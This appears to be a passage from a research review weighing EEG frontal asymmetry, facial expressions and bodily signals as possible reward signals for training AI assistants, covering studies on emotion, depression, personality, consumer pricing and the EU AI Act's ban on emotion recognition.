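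Brief pictures do sometimes shift frontal asymmetry. Wise, Huang and colleagues (2023) recorded 77 children aged 8 to 12 and found that threatening images and faces shifted asymmetry to the right. Threatening words did not, which is discouraging for using asymmetry to evaluate text.

In two EEG studies with 70 participants in total, people chose whether to approach or avoid options that combined pain with a monetary reward. Their choices were not associated with any frontal asymmetry, whether or not they had chronic pain. Real pain and money should engage people more than photographs do, so weak stimuli are a less convincing explanation for this result.

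### Prices and purchases

Marketing researchers have tried to use frontal asymmetry much as an AI company would, to learn how much someone likes a particular thing. *A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures* is fairly positive about this use and reports that many studies found the asymmetry during the positive parts of advertisements.

The pilot study *Frontal alpha asymmetry and instructed satisfaction-rating changes after price presentation*, published in November 2026, shows how difficult it is to get from there to a single judgement. Students in Thailand saw 60 bags, appliances and pieces of furniture from online shops. They viewed each product for three seconds and rated their satisfaction with it from 1 to 9, then viewed its price for three seconds and rated it again. The researchers calculated asymmetry from the three seconds when the price was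 on the screen. They recruited 21 people and analysed data from 19, who contributed 820 usable trials in which the rating changed, rising in 445 and falling in 375.

To work as a reward signal, asymmetry would need to rise and fall with satisfaction. The researchers found no sign of this. For each point of change in the rating, the score changed by −0.003, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.015 to 0.008. The association with the first rating was slightly stronger, with a score about 0.018 higher for each extra point of liking for the product, although the interval just included zero. Even if that figure is right, scores would differ by about 0.14 between the worst and best possible ratings, while scores on single trials had a standard deviation of 0.51.

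The researchers' main hypothesis was that the relationship between asymmetry and the size of a change differed between upward and downward changes. Over all the trials, the result was inconclusive (p = 0.093). The difference was significant in the first half of the session (p = 0.010) but not in the second. The researchers then reanalysed the first half in five other ways, none of which clearly supported the hypothesis. Two used other pairs of electrodes, one used a method that emphasises activity close to each electrode, one fitted the alpha range to each person, and one used the conventional formula, which, unlike their main version, does not divide alpha by total power.

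They also ran the same analysis on the second before the price appeared. Across all trials, the association was about twice as large in that second as it was after the price appeared, and it was significant (p = 0.0004). Participants hadn't yet seen the price or given the second rating, so this can't have been a reaction to the price. It might reflect a passing state that comes before large revisions, brain activity left over from the first rating, or chance, since the researchers made many comparisons. Software that analyzed only the three seconds after the price appeared would have attributed to the price an association that was already present.

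Finally, the researchers trained a program to tell from asymmetry alone whether a rating had gone up or down, and tested it on people whose data it had not seen. The AUC, the chance that it ranked a random upward change above a random downward one, was 0.538, where 0.5 is guessing. The interval, 0.476 to 0.564, includes 0.5, so the program may have no ability with new people. It was right on 54.0 per cent of trials, while always answering "up" would have been right on 54.3 per cent. It also did no better on large changes, which should have been easier to classify, though few trials had them.

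This is weak evidence against the index, because the researchers told participants that the second rating had to differ from the first, unless the first was at the end of the scale. About half of the changes were a single point, and participants may have made many of these only to comply, leaving no real change in preference for a decoder to detect. Someone who started at 8 also had much more room to go down than up. The sample was small and young, and everyone saw the same products in the same order, with more expensive ones in the first half. A fairer test would let people keep their first rating.

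In *Frontal Brain Asymmetry and Willingness to Pay*, Ramsøy, Skov and colleagues (2018) gave people a better reason to answer sincerely. Sixteen women wearing 14-electrode wireless headsets each looked at 40 products and said how much they would pay for each one, up to 2,000 Danish kroner (about $330). Some participants could receive a product they had bid on, with its price deducted from a cash payment. Gamma asymmetry (25 to 40 Hz) predicted the bids across the 640 decisions (p = 0.0038), but alpha asymmetry did not (p = 0.19). The alpha result was in the expected direction, however, and a sample of 16 is too small to rule out a modest effect.

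Gamma is not an obvious replacement. When Ramsøy and colleagues separated the products by type, more gamma on the left went with higher bids for bags but lower bids for everyday consumer goods. A company that rewarded its assistant for left-sided gamma would therefore need to know when this relationship reverses. Muscles in the face and scalp also produce electrical activity at these frequencies, so a frown or a clenched jaw can contaminate the signal.

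### Trying to shift the asymmetry itself

Most of these experiments changed what people felt and then measured brain activity. *No support for a single session of EEG feedback for modulating asymmetry* instead tried to change the asymmetry directly, by giving people feedback from their own EEG. The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned 66 healthy people to 30 minutes of feedback meant to increase activity on either the left or the right. They measured resting asymmetry before and after, and found no shift.

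This result slightly supports the hope that users could not easily learn to fake the marker. But it comes from one session of one kind of feedback, and longer training might work. The trial also could not show whether changing the asymmetry changes how people feel, because the asymmetry never changed.

### From the marker back to the feeling

Even if an experiment were perfectly repeatable, researchers would still have to infer approval from the marker, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. *Frontal asymmetry as a mediator and moderator of emotion* distinguishes studies that estimate how likely an EEG pattern is given a feeling or behaviour from studies that estimate how likely the behaviour is given the EEG pattern. Most of the experiments above do only the first.

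Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(approval given a raised marker) = P(raised marker given approval) × P(approval) / P(raised marker)

Suppose an assistant gives a reader 100 answers. She approves of 50, is indifferent to 30, and is angry about 20 and eager to correct them. The marker rises for 60 per cent of the answers she approves of, 60 per cent of those that anger her, and 30 per cent of the rest, which makes 30 + 12 + 9 = 51 rises. She approves of only 30 of those 51 answers, or 59 per cent. The company could already have put the probability of approval at 50 per cent without the headband, so a rise in the marker adds very little information.

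This causes a worse problem in training. Suppose an update makes the assistant much more irritating, so that the reader now approves of 20 answers, is indifferent to 30 and is angry about 50. The marker still rises 51 times (12 + 9 + 30), so the company's reward is unchanged even though approval has fallen by more than half. If the assistant instead kept its 50 approved answers but made the reader angry with all the others, the marker would rise 60 times, so training on it would favour that change.

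The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever anger raises the marker as much as approval does and more than indifference does. A company could reduce the problem by combining asymmetry with a second signal that distinguishes anger from pleasure, such as the user's words. It would then have to show that asymmetry adds information that the second signal doesn't already provide.

### Stronger emotions and better recordings

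Defenders of the index can reasonably explain many of its failures with the capability model, which Coan, Allen and McKnight proposed in 2006. In this model, asymmetry depends on both the emotional demands of a situation and a person's capacity to respond to them, so differences between people should be clearer during an emotional task than at rest. The model fits the results for panic disorder and dessert, and it explains why a photograph that means nothing to the viewer has no effect.

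The model is less useful for rewarding an AI system. Most answers from an assistant are closer to a neutral photograph than to an emergency, so the model predicts little response to them. If the same answer produces different shifts in different people, the company would also have to calibrate its decoder for each user. The model also covers only when a response appears, so it can't be used to tell whether the response is approval or anger.

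Another defence is that the recordings may not isolate frontal activity. An EEG voltage is the difference between an electrode and a reference, such as the average of all the electrodes or a pair behind the ears. Electrical activity also spreads through the head, so strong alpha from the back of the brain can reach F3 and F4 and make a difference between the two sides look frontal. Current source density reduces this problem by comparing each electrode with its neighbours to estimate the current near it. *Frontal asymmetry as a mediator and moderator of emotion* recommends this method for drawing conclusions about frontal regions.

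Scores from this method correlate only weakly with scores from the traditional references, so if the newer scores are the right ones, some established findings may come from activity outside the frontal lobes. Harmon-Jones used electrodes behind the ears as the reference in a 2007 study of anger, so his results are open to the same doubt. A company might not care where in the brain its signal comes from, but it would then need direct evidence that the signal predicts approval, because it could not rely on the theory linking frontal asymmetry to approach.

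Source estimation goes further and calculates which parts of the brain probably produced the voltages on the scalp. *Frontal Brain Asymmetry and Reward Responsiveness* used it to link 18 people's resting alpha activity in two prefrontal regions, one clearly on the left, to their responses to rewards in a memory task. Both methods work best with many electrodes, which a headband does not have. The price study used current source density with 15 electrodes and got an estimate close to zero, but the method may have been unreliable with so few.

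## Studies of faces, skin and heart as signs of feeling

Other signals are much easier to collect than EEG. A laptop camera can film a reader's face, and a smartwatch can record her pulse. A company could use these signals instead of frontal asymmetry, or combine them with it to tell angry readers from pleased ones. Researchers have already trained artificial agents on facial expressions.

### What each marker registers

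Facial electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of facial muscles through electrodes on the skin. Researchers mostly record the zygomaticus major, which pulls up the corners of the mouth in a smile, and the corrugator supercilii, which draws the eyebrows together in a frown. Trained coders or software can also use the Facial Action Coding System to divide movements visible on video into small units, such as a raised cheek or a lowered brow.

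Skin conductance has a slowly changing level and responses that last a few seconds. Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. Pupils widen when people are aroused, but also in dim light and during mental effort, so a dark picture or a difficult paragraph can widen them whether or not the person likes it.

### How often faces match feelings

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed the evidence on six emotions and the face that people expect with each, such as a smile for happiness or a scowl for anger. They assessed reliability, which is how often the expected face appears when someone feels the emotion (not agreement between repeated measurements), and specificity, which is how rarely the face appears without the emotion.

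A meta-analysis, or statistical summary of many studies, covered 47 studies and 3,599 people. On average, people made the expected facial expression in 19 per cent of emotional episodes, with averages for single emotions between 15 and 25 per cent. The intensity of the expression and the intensity of the emotion had an average correlation of 0.32. The expected expression therefore appeared more often than chance would predict, but was absent from most episodes.

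Barrett told The Times, in *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), that angry people scowl about 25 per cent of the time. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 20 of an assistant's 100 answers anger a reader. At that rate she would scowl at 5 of them, and a camera looking for scowls would miss the other 15.

Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies don't report how often a facial expression appears without the emotion. That rate strongly affects how reliably an expression indicates a feeling. Suppose a reader enjoys half of the answers and smiles at 20 per cent of those. If she also smiles at 2 per cent of the answers she doesn't enjoy, 91 per cent of her smiles are at answers she enjoyed. If she smiles at 15 per cent of the answers she doesn't enjoy, the figure falls to 57 per cent.

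Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) later published a revised version of their meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* They found that the average co-occurrence of emotions and their predicted faces was 0.13 for complete expressions and 0.23 when they also counted partial ones. The correlation between the intensity of the facial expression and the reported emotion was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

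*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It points out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. It also objects that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded studies of amusement, and studies that compared the same person's reactions at different moments, from their main analysis of happiness. It argues that including them would have strengthened the association.

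The two sides disagree mostly about what to compare the result with. An effect can be large by the standards of social psychology and still be weak evidence about one person at one moment. Suppose a reader sees two answers, and the strength of her smile correlates at 0.30 with her enjoyment. If smile strength and enjoyment both follow a bell curve, she will prefer the answer that produced the bigger smile about 60 per cent of the time, or 67 per cent if the correlation is 0.50.

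If the critics are right about comparisons within one person, however, the figure of 0.30 may be too pessimistic for a reward signal.

Barrett and colleagues also note that no such study has an objective test for happiness or anger, so researchers usually rely on what participants report or on what a situation should make people feel. A match between a face and a report doesn't prove that either is accurate. A company that checked its camera only against readers' ratings could likewise show that smiles predict the ratings, but not that smiles measure approval more accurately than the ratings do.

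### Smiling for other people

Every society has display rules, norms about which feelings to show and when. People smile at a disappointing present to be kind, or keep a straight face when a rival stumbles. The privacy group EPIC, in comments to the Dutch data protection authority, notes that angry people often look calm or amused to avoid conflict. People also smile when they are embarrassed.

Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people who weren't happy produced a Duchenne smile on purpose. This smile involves the muscle around the eye, and some psychologists had hoped it would be a sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues also describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners made a Duchenne smile in the first study, and 25 of 119 in the second. All eight smiles in the first came while the fighter was interacting with someone.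 Across the studies, interaction with the audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

A person reading alone has less reason to smile out of politeness, so her smiles should be better evidence of pleasure. But she may also smile much less, leaving the camera with little to record. An assistant that speaks in a warm voice might make her smile out of politeness again, and the company would then be rewarding friendliness as well as good answers.

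People also make more stereotyped faces on request than spontaneously. When students in several countries posed the expressions they thought they made, their poses matched the expected faces considerably better than spontaneous reactions do. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people may pose according to their beliefs about emotion, and cite some evidence that separate brain circuits control deliberate and involuntary movements. A decoder tested on posed faces would therefore seem more accurate than it would be with actual readers.

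### Arousal and pleasantness

Bodily reactions could avoid the problem of people expressing approval out of politeness, since few people can deliberately control their sweat or pupils. But many of these reactions accompany both good and bad feelings. A reader's palms may sweat because an answer delights her or because it tells her she has lost her savings. According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, skin conductance and pupil size mainly follow arousal, while facial muscle activity follows valence.

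Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, combined 202 laboratory studies to test whether each emotion has its own bodily pattern. The studies had used films, memories, insults and other methods to provoke emotions. The table gives the average change from baseline in some of the conditions, in standard deviations:

| Condition | Skin conductance responses | Heart rate | Heart rate variability |
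|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Anger | 0.45 | 0.52 | −0.18 |
| Fear | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Disgust | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Neutral | 0.15 | 0.21 | −0.09 |

Skin conductance rose almost equally for happiness and anger. If the responses follow bell curves with equal spread, a program that used only skin conductance would tell happiness from anger with an AUC of about 0.51, barely better than guessing, and happiness from a neutral state with an AUC of about 0.60. These figures are rough because they compare averages from different studies, but they show that skin conductance is better suited to detecting that something has affected a reader than whether she liked it.

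*Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* lists heart rate among the measures that follow valence, but in Siegel's figures it rose for happiness as well as for anger and fear. Changes in heart rate variability were too uncertain to distinguish from zero for any of these emotions.

Siegel and colleagues also trained a program to identify emotions from several bodily measures together. It was right in 31.5 per cent of cases, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing among its six categories. It recognised anger best, but it also mislabelled many other cases as anger. The program used average results from whole studies, which should have made its task easier than judging one person's reaction. But more than half the values were missing and the researchers had to estimate them, which could have hidden real patterns.

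Other research gives more support to the idea of bodily patterns. *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, a paper on detecting anger with an optical pulse sensor, cites Kreibig's review of 134 studies. In most of them, heart rate rose and its variability fell when people became angry. This is compatible with Siegel's results, because a reaction can be typical of anger without being unique to it.

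In *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions*, healthy older adults watched short clips meant to provoke five emotions. Certain bodily states appeared more often during some clips than others, so changes over time may contain information that Siegel's averages lose. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so the study could not rule out effects of order or tiredness.

An AI company also has an easier task than the one Siegel's meta-analysis examined, because it doesn't have to tell fear from disgust if it can tell pleasant reactions from unpleasant ones. Siegel and colleagues left out facial EMG partly because researchers generally think the smiling and frowning muscles reflect pleasantness rather than particular emotions.

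Facial EMG is therefore a more promising marker of momentary liking than skin conductance or heart rate. The correlation of 0.30 for facial expressions is a rough guide to how strong the link might be. EMG could do better because it detects movements too small to see, and because a relaxed brow may indicate liking even without a smile. It works best when someone sits alone, still and silent, looking at one thing at a time. Talking and eating move the smiling muscle, and people frown when they concentrate or look into bright light. So an excellent but difficult explanation might make a reader frown from effort, and a reward based on her brow activity would favour easier answers.

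### Differences between people and cultures

A decoder that works for one group may misread people in another. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* reports how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 videos. Facial movements meant largely the same things across these cultures, but many expressions were more nuanced in Japan. If a company calibrated its software on broad American smiles, it could underestimate how much Japanese users liked its assistant. Comparing each user's expressions with that user's usual ones would reduce this error.

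The same study predicted the average feeling about each video very accurately from people's average expressions, although expressions varied a great deal between individuals. Averaging can produce this result because it cancels out much of the individual variation. If each viewer's expression had a correlation of 0.30 with how pleasant a video is, and the viewers' deviations were independent, the average expression of 50 viewers would have a correlation of about 0.91.

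The case for using faces as a reward is strongest when a company can pool reactions from many people who read the same answer. But pooling doesn't remove errors that people share, such as smiling at the jokes in a useless answer. Most conversations with an assistant also have only one reader, so the company would have to pool reactions to similar answers instead.

The evidence covers some populations much better than others. Barrett and colleagues found no studies that had measured spontaneous facial movements during emotions in small, remote societies. The choice of participants can matter even within one country. In the fear studies that Siegel and colleagues collected, heart rate hardly changed in students but rose considerably in other members of the community. *Fear-Related Psychophysiological Patterns Are Situation and Individual Dependent* reports that bodily reactions during fear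 vary with both the person and the situation.

Researchers who defend facial expressions as signs of emotion have adapted their theory to account for some of this variety. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Keltner and Cordaro accept that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and argue that researchers should also study the voice, gaze, touch and movements of the head and body. A commentary on Barrett's review, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, similarly recommends measuring several kinds of signal together. According to van Heijst and Kret (2025), the rival theories of emotion address different questions and can complement each other. Even without settling that dispute, a company needs evidence that a combination of signals tracks approval of the kind of answers it wants to reward.

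### Software that recognises emotions

Automatic emotion recognition adds another source of error, because the software learns from examples that people have labelled. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have confused three questions: which expressions people make when they feel something, how accurately others infer the feeling, and how others react to a face whatever the person feels. Research has traditionally relied on posed faces. Software that labels a posed smile "happy" may have learned what observers expect happiness to look like, but still be poor at detecting whether someone is happy.

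Even professional actors vary in how they portray the same emotion. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios. Researchers coded their facial movements and used machine learning to look for patterns across 13 categories of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions. The result for happiness is encouraging for detecting approval, although the actors were trying to communicate emotion and most readers are not.

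People rated the same photographs differently when they also read the scenario. An AI model that processes both images and text could use context in a similar way by combining a video of the reader with the conversation. But it might infer her approval almost entirely from the words. To test this, researchers could record spontaneous reactions from people who were not in the model's training data, then compare its predictions with and without the video against what those people later said about the answers. Agreement with human observers would be weaker evidence, because the observers might make the same mistakes as the model.

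### The European Union's restrictions

Doubts about this technology have also influenced the law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical and safety purposes. *Recital 44*, one of the numbered explanations that come before the Act's articles, expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because emotional expression varies between cultures and situations and even within one person. It lists their main shortcomings as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and colleagues used the same three criteria to assess the evidence on faces.

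The recital also raises concerns that better software would not resolve. It describes these systems as intrusive and cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where an employee or student may find it hard to refuse.

The European Union amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a June press release, presents the amendments as simplifications that keep the law's main provisions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval at the end of that month. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a November summary, describes delays to some duties, simpler rules for smaller organisations, and new restrictions on uses such as sexual deepfakes. The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education therefore appears to remain in force.

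The ban could directly affect the training of AI assistants, because many of the people who rate answers do so as paid work. A company that filmed its raters in Europe to infer how they felt about each answer would probably violate it. Using headbands instead would probably also be banned, since the Act's definition of biometric data includes physiological characteristics. This ban does not cover customers who use an assistant at home.

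The company might reply that it infers what raters want rather than what they feel. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban seems to leave out the inference of intentions, although the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes it. But that definition also covers satisfaction and amusement, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Recital 18*. If a decoder estimates whether a rater is satisfied with an answer, the company would find it hard to argue that it infers only intentions.

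## Studies that compare people by personality and depression

Frontal asymmetry scores differ from person to person even when people sit quietly with nothing to like or dislike. Psychologists have long tried to link these resting differences to depression and personality. These studies matter for AI feedback because a company would collect scores from many raters whose usual scores differ.

Suppose one rater usually scores high on a marker and mostly asks the assistant for poems, while another usually scores low and mostly asks about tax. If the company pools their scores without adjusting for this difference, poems will appear to please people more than tax advice, even if both raters are equally happy with every answer. The more a marker depends on who is wearing the sensor, the more a system trained on it learns about its raters rather than its own behaviour.

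The company could correct for these differences if it knew what they meant. For example, if people with depression reliably had lower scores, a short questionnaire would help predict each rater's usual score, and software could subtract the prediction.

### Depression

*No relationship between frontal alpha asymmetry and depressive disorders* (Kołodziej and colleagues) dates the first reports on the asymmetry in depression to 1983. Many researchers have since found that depressed people have relatively more alpha on the left, which gives them a lower score. If more alpha means less activity, as is usually assumed, this fits the approach account, because people with depression often lose the motivation to pursue things.

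In a 2006 meta-analysis, *Depression, anxiety, and resting frontal EEG asymmetry*, Thibodeau and colleagues combined the early studies and found moderate effects of similar size for depression and anxiety. Psychologists often express such effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and by convention call 0.5 moderate. If *d* is 0.5 and scores follow a bell curve, a random patient scores lower than a random healthy person about 64 per cent of the time.

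Two of Thibodeau's other results are puzzling. The effect was smaller in studies of people who had both depression and anxiety, and among adults it was larger in studies with shorter recordings. Shorter recordings are noisier, so they should make an effect look smaller. Perhaps researchers who ran quick studies were more likely to publish them if they found an effect.

Later evidence is much less favourable. *Frontal alpha asymmetry as a diagnostic marker in depression* (2017), a meta-analysis by van der Vinne and colleagues, covered 16 studies with 1,883 patients and 2,161 healthy people. The average effect was −0.007, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.090 to 0.075. Even if the true effect were at the end of the interval that most favours the theory, a patient would score lower than a healthy person in only about 53 of 100 pairs.

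The studies' results varied so much that van der Vinne and colleagues excluded some studies before calculating this average. To explain the variation, they analyzed a large dataset and found that the relationship between asymmetry and severity depended on sex and age. Compared with healthy people of the same sex and age group, severely depressed women over 53 had more alpha on the right, while severely depressed men over 53 had more on the left. Only the men fit the traditional pattern. The same interaction appeared in an independent sample, so it may be real, but it concerns a small group of patients. To use it, a company would have to ask about each rater's sex, age and symptoms, then raise some scores and lower others.

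In another review, *Resting-state EEG activity in depression*, Heitmann, Siani and colleagues (2026) covered 14 studies that compared patients with healthy people. Six found more alpha on the left in patients, seven found no difference and one found the reverse. If depression had no effect and researchers published everything, we would expect fewer than one of the 14 to find a significant difference in either direction. So either depression has a real effect in some groups of patients, or researchers reported their results selectively.

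Only nine of these studies gave enough detail for a meta-analysis. The average effect was −0.08, close to the 2017 figure, but the interval ran from −0.87 to 0.71, about ten times as wide as the 2017 interval. Heitmann and colleagues kept studies that disagreed with one another and used a method that allows the true effect to differ between studies, so the disagreement widens the interval. Their estimate is compatible with no effect or a large effect in either direction, so it does little to confirm the 2017 result.

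Asymmetry was not clearly related to the severity of depression either. Across six studies, the average correlation was −0.06, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.20. Heitmann and colleagues also cite another recent meta-analysis that did find more left-sided alpha in depression, and they call the evidence inconclusive. Most of the studies they reviewed were small, with a median of 68 participants. A study needs about 128 to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

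### The same data analysed 270 ways

EEG researchers make many choices when they process and analyze a recording, and often several options are reasonable. In a multiverse analysis, they try many combinations of these options and report all the results. This shows whether a finding depends on one particular choice.

Kołodziej and colleagues did this for depression with five datasets, three of their own and two public ones. The datasets contained usable recordings of 388 people who were not taking medication and who rested with their eyes closed. The researchers varied four things:

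| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How to represent the signal | Voltages relative to the average of all electrodes; current source density; estimated sources inside the brain |
| Where to look | F3–F4 and F7–F8, the pair nearer the temples; all frontal pairs; all frontal electrodes, without subtracting left from right |
| Whom to compare | Diagnosed and healthy people; healthy people and those with symptoms but no diagnosis; everyone, by severity; diagnosed people only, by severity |
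| What to adjust for | Nothing; age and sex, with education where available |

Some combinations were impossible, for example because one dataset included no diagnosed patients. Of the 270 analyses that remained, 13 gave significant results, about as many as chance alone would produce at the usual threshold of one in twenty. Only five showed the traditional pattern. Six showed the opposite, and two showed a difference in alpha that was about the same on both sides of the head.

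The most conventional comparison, between patients and healthy people at electrodes F3 and F4, shows how fragile the results were. In a dataset from Warsaw, patients had lower scores than healthy people, as the theory predicts (p = 0.043). In a dataset from Lanzhou, patients had higher scores (p = 0.007). The Warsaw difference was no longer significant when the data were analyzed with current source density instead of the average reference (p = 0.896).

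An AI company would face the same choices when writing its software. If it tried several methods on a pilot group and kept the one whose scores best matched the raters' stated opinions, the match could be due to chance. With new raters, the same method might work poorly or even give the opposite result.

The 270 analyses reused the same five datasets, so they were not independent, and comparing their 13 successes with the number expected by chance is only a rough test. The combined data are better evidence. When Kołodziej and colleagues pooled 102 patients and 144 healthy people, the effect at F3 and F4 was 0.147 (interval −0.111 to 0.396), whereas the traditional theory predicts a negative effect. After they adjusted for age, sex and education, the effect was −0.011, and the data were about seven times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

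Statistical adjustment also changed results within single datasets. The Lanzhou patients had less education than the healthy comparison group, and in an analysis of all frontal pairs, their unexpected result was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for age, sex and education. In the Warsaw dataset, a result that had narrowly missed significance became significant after adjustment for age and sex. A rater's usual score may therefore partly reflect characteristics unrelated to mood.

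A small effect could still exist. Just over half of the pooled patients had only mild depression, and the analyses of estimated brain sources mostly leaned in the traditional direction. Two of the eight source comparisons between patients and healthy people were significant, but both came from the same dataset, one with adjustment and one without. In the pooled data, the source comparisons between the two groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.077 and 0.066). The researchers did not have scans of each person's head, which would have made the source estimates more precise. But a headband with a few electrodes could not produce such estimates, so an effect that appears only in them would not help the company.

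### When depression lifts

Recovery from depression greatly changes how people feel, so it is a useful test of whether resting asymmetry follows mood. In *Stability of frontal alpha asymmetry in depressed patients during antidepressant treatment* (2019), van der Vinne, Vollebregt and colleagues analysed recordings of 453 patients before and after eight weeks on one of three antidepressants. The patients' average score on a standard depression scale fell from 21.6 to 9.0. Their average asymmetry did not change detectably, and changes in patients' asymmetry were almost uncorrelated with changes in their depression (r = 0.039).

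Asymmetry was not very stable in individual patients. The ICC between the two recordings was only 0.276, and the average stayed the same because some patients' scores rose while others' fell. These changes had little to do with whether the patients felt better.

Each recording lasted only two minutes per condition, so much of this change may have been noise, which could have hidden a modest link with recovery. Every patient also took a drug, and the drugs' effects could in principle have cancelled an effect of recovery. Even so, a marker that doesn't detectably follow recovery from depression is a poor candidate for detecting how much a reader likes a paragraph, unless it responds much better to brief reactions than to lasting moods.

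Asymmetry may still help doctors choose treatments. Among women who took either of two SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, those who improved had relatively more alpha on the right, both before and after eight weeks of treatment. Van der Vinne and colleagues estimate that choosing drugs by the direction of the asymmetry would have raised the remission rate from 47 per cent to between 56 and 58 per cent. If other trials confirm this, asymmetry could predict how some people respond to a drug without showing how they feel now.

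### Personality

Researchers also expected asymmetry to reflect personality in healthy people. If the left frontal region drives approach, outgoing people who readily pursue rewards should have higher scores and anxious people lower ones. *Resting Frontal EEG Asymmetry and Personality Traits* (Kuper, Käckenmester and Wacker, 2019) tested this by combining 79 samples totalling 5,700 people. Asymmetry explained less than 0.4 per cent of the variance in either extraversion or neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions. The extraversion category included sensitivity to reward and a tendency towards positive feelings, the traits for which the theory makes its clearest predictions.

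A share of 0.4 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. With a correlation that small, the person with the higher of two scores is the more extraverted about 52 per cent of the time. A study would need almost 2,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, but the samples that Kuper and colleagues collected averaged 72 people. Most of the statistically significant results from samples of that size would greatly exaggerate the effect, and many would be false positives.

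The correlation would be weak even if both measures were perfectly reliable. Correcting for their reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.81 would raise it only to about 0.09, which would still explain less than 1 per cent of the variance.

For other traits, the effect was small for a tendency to anger and not significant for impulsivity. It was small to medium for defensiveness, but very few studies had measured defensiveness. All the effects shrank further when Kuper and colleagues adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results.

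In the European Journal of Personality interview *A conversation with Niclas Kuper*, Kuper suggested that a strong tendency to pursue rewards might show only when a reward is available, so measurements taken at rest may miss it. This idea is close to the capability model, and Kuper says there is some preliminary evidence for it. It is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it gives the company no way to predict a rater's usual score from her personality.

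### Stable scores without a known meaning

A measurement can be fairly stable within a person but almost unrelated to the traits that psychologists thought it measured. Hagemann and colleagues attributed about 60 per cent of the variance in resting asymmetry to lasting differences between people. If extraversion accounts for at most 1 of those 60 percentage points, nearly all the lasting variation has some other source.

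Stable differences of unknown origin between raters are a problem for a company because they shift one rater's scores relative to another's, and personality questionnaires can't correct them. If raters' usual scores had a standard deviation of 0.0900, subtracting the part that extraversion predicts would reduce it only to about 0.0898.

The company could instead subtract each rater's resting baseline, which removes any constant difference between raters, whatever its cause. But baselines drift from day to day, subtraction adds noise, and the company couldn't tell from a baseline whether a rise above it means approval.

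### Sex, age, anatomy and medication

A few lasting characteristics may affect the scores. In *Characterizing Population EEG Dynamics throughout Adulthood*, Hashemi, Pino and colleagues (2016) analysed home recordings from 6,029 users of the Muse headband. On average, the ratio of right to left frontal alpha was 7 to 9 per cent lower in women than in men. Age had little effect on asymmetry, but it changed other measurements, such as the frequency at which alpha was strongest, which fell steadily as people got older.

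If women and men used an assistant for different things, a company that ignored the measured difference between the sexes could mistake it for a difference in approval. That difference may be larger or smaller in other groups, because the users studied had bought a meditation device and nearly three-quarters of them were men. Some of the researchers also worked for the headband's maker.

The recordings give two further reasons for caution. Users' average frontal asymmetry was almost the same when they thought of examples of a category as when they meditated. Hashemi and colleagues take this as a sign that asymmetry reflects a trait rather than a state. They also rejected 47 per cent of the original sessions because the signal contained too much interference. An AI company that used similar equipment and equally strict rules could lose about half of its feedback.

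Anatomy may also contribute. Hagemann, Hewig and colleagues (2008), in *Skull thickness and magnitude of EEG alpha activity*, raised the possibility that some differences in alpha come from skull thickness rather than brain function. This could affect the asymmetry score if the bone were thicker on one side. *Relationship of resting EEG with anatomical MRI measures* reports that, in a sample of 75, people with a thinner cortex tended to have more alpha. The link was strongest towards the back right of the head. This is evidence that anatomy is related to alpha power, but not that it causes differences in frontal asymmetry.

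The evidence on medication is limited. Heitmann and colleagues note that many depression studies failed to control for its possible effects on EEG. The three antidepressants in the 2019 trial did not detectably shift average asymmetry or clearly differ from one another, but other drugs might affect it.

### Decoders that recognise the wearer

A company might train a program to find its own patterns in the EEG instead of using frontal asymmetry. Such programs can also pick up patterns that identify the wearer. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026), a survey, describes a standard neural network that correctly identified which of 40 people was being recorded 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. In another study it covers, EEG features grouped by person rather than by emotional state.

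In an experiment reported in *When Certificates Fail* (2026), a simple program correctly identified which of 15 people a recording came from in 48 per cent of cases, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. The program had trained only on other sessions, so it was not just recognising moments from the same recording.

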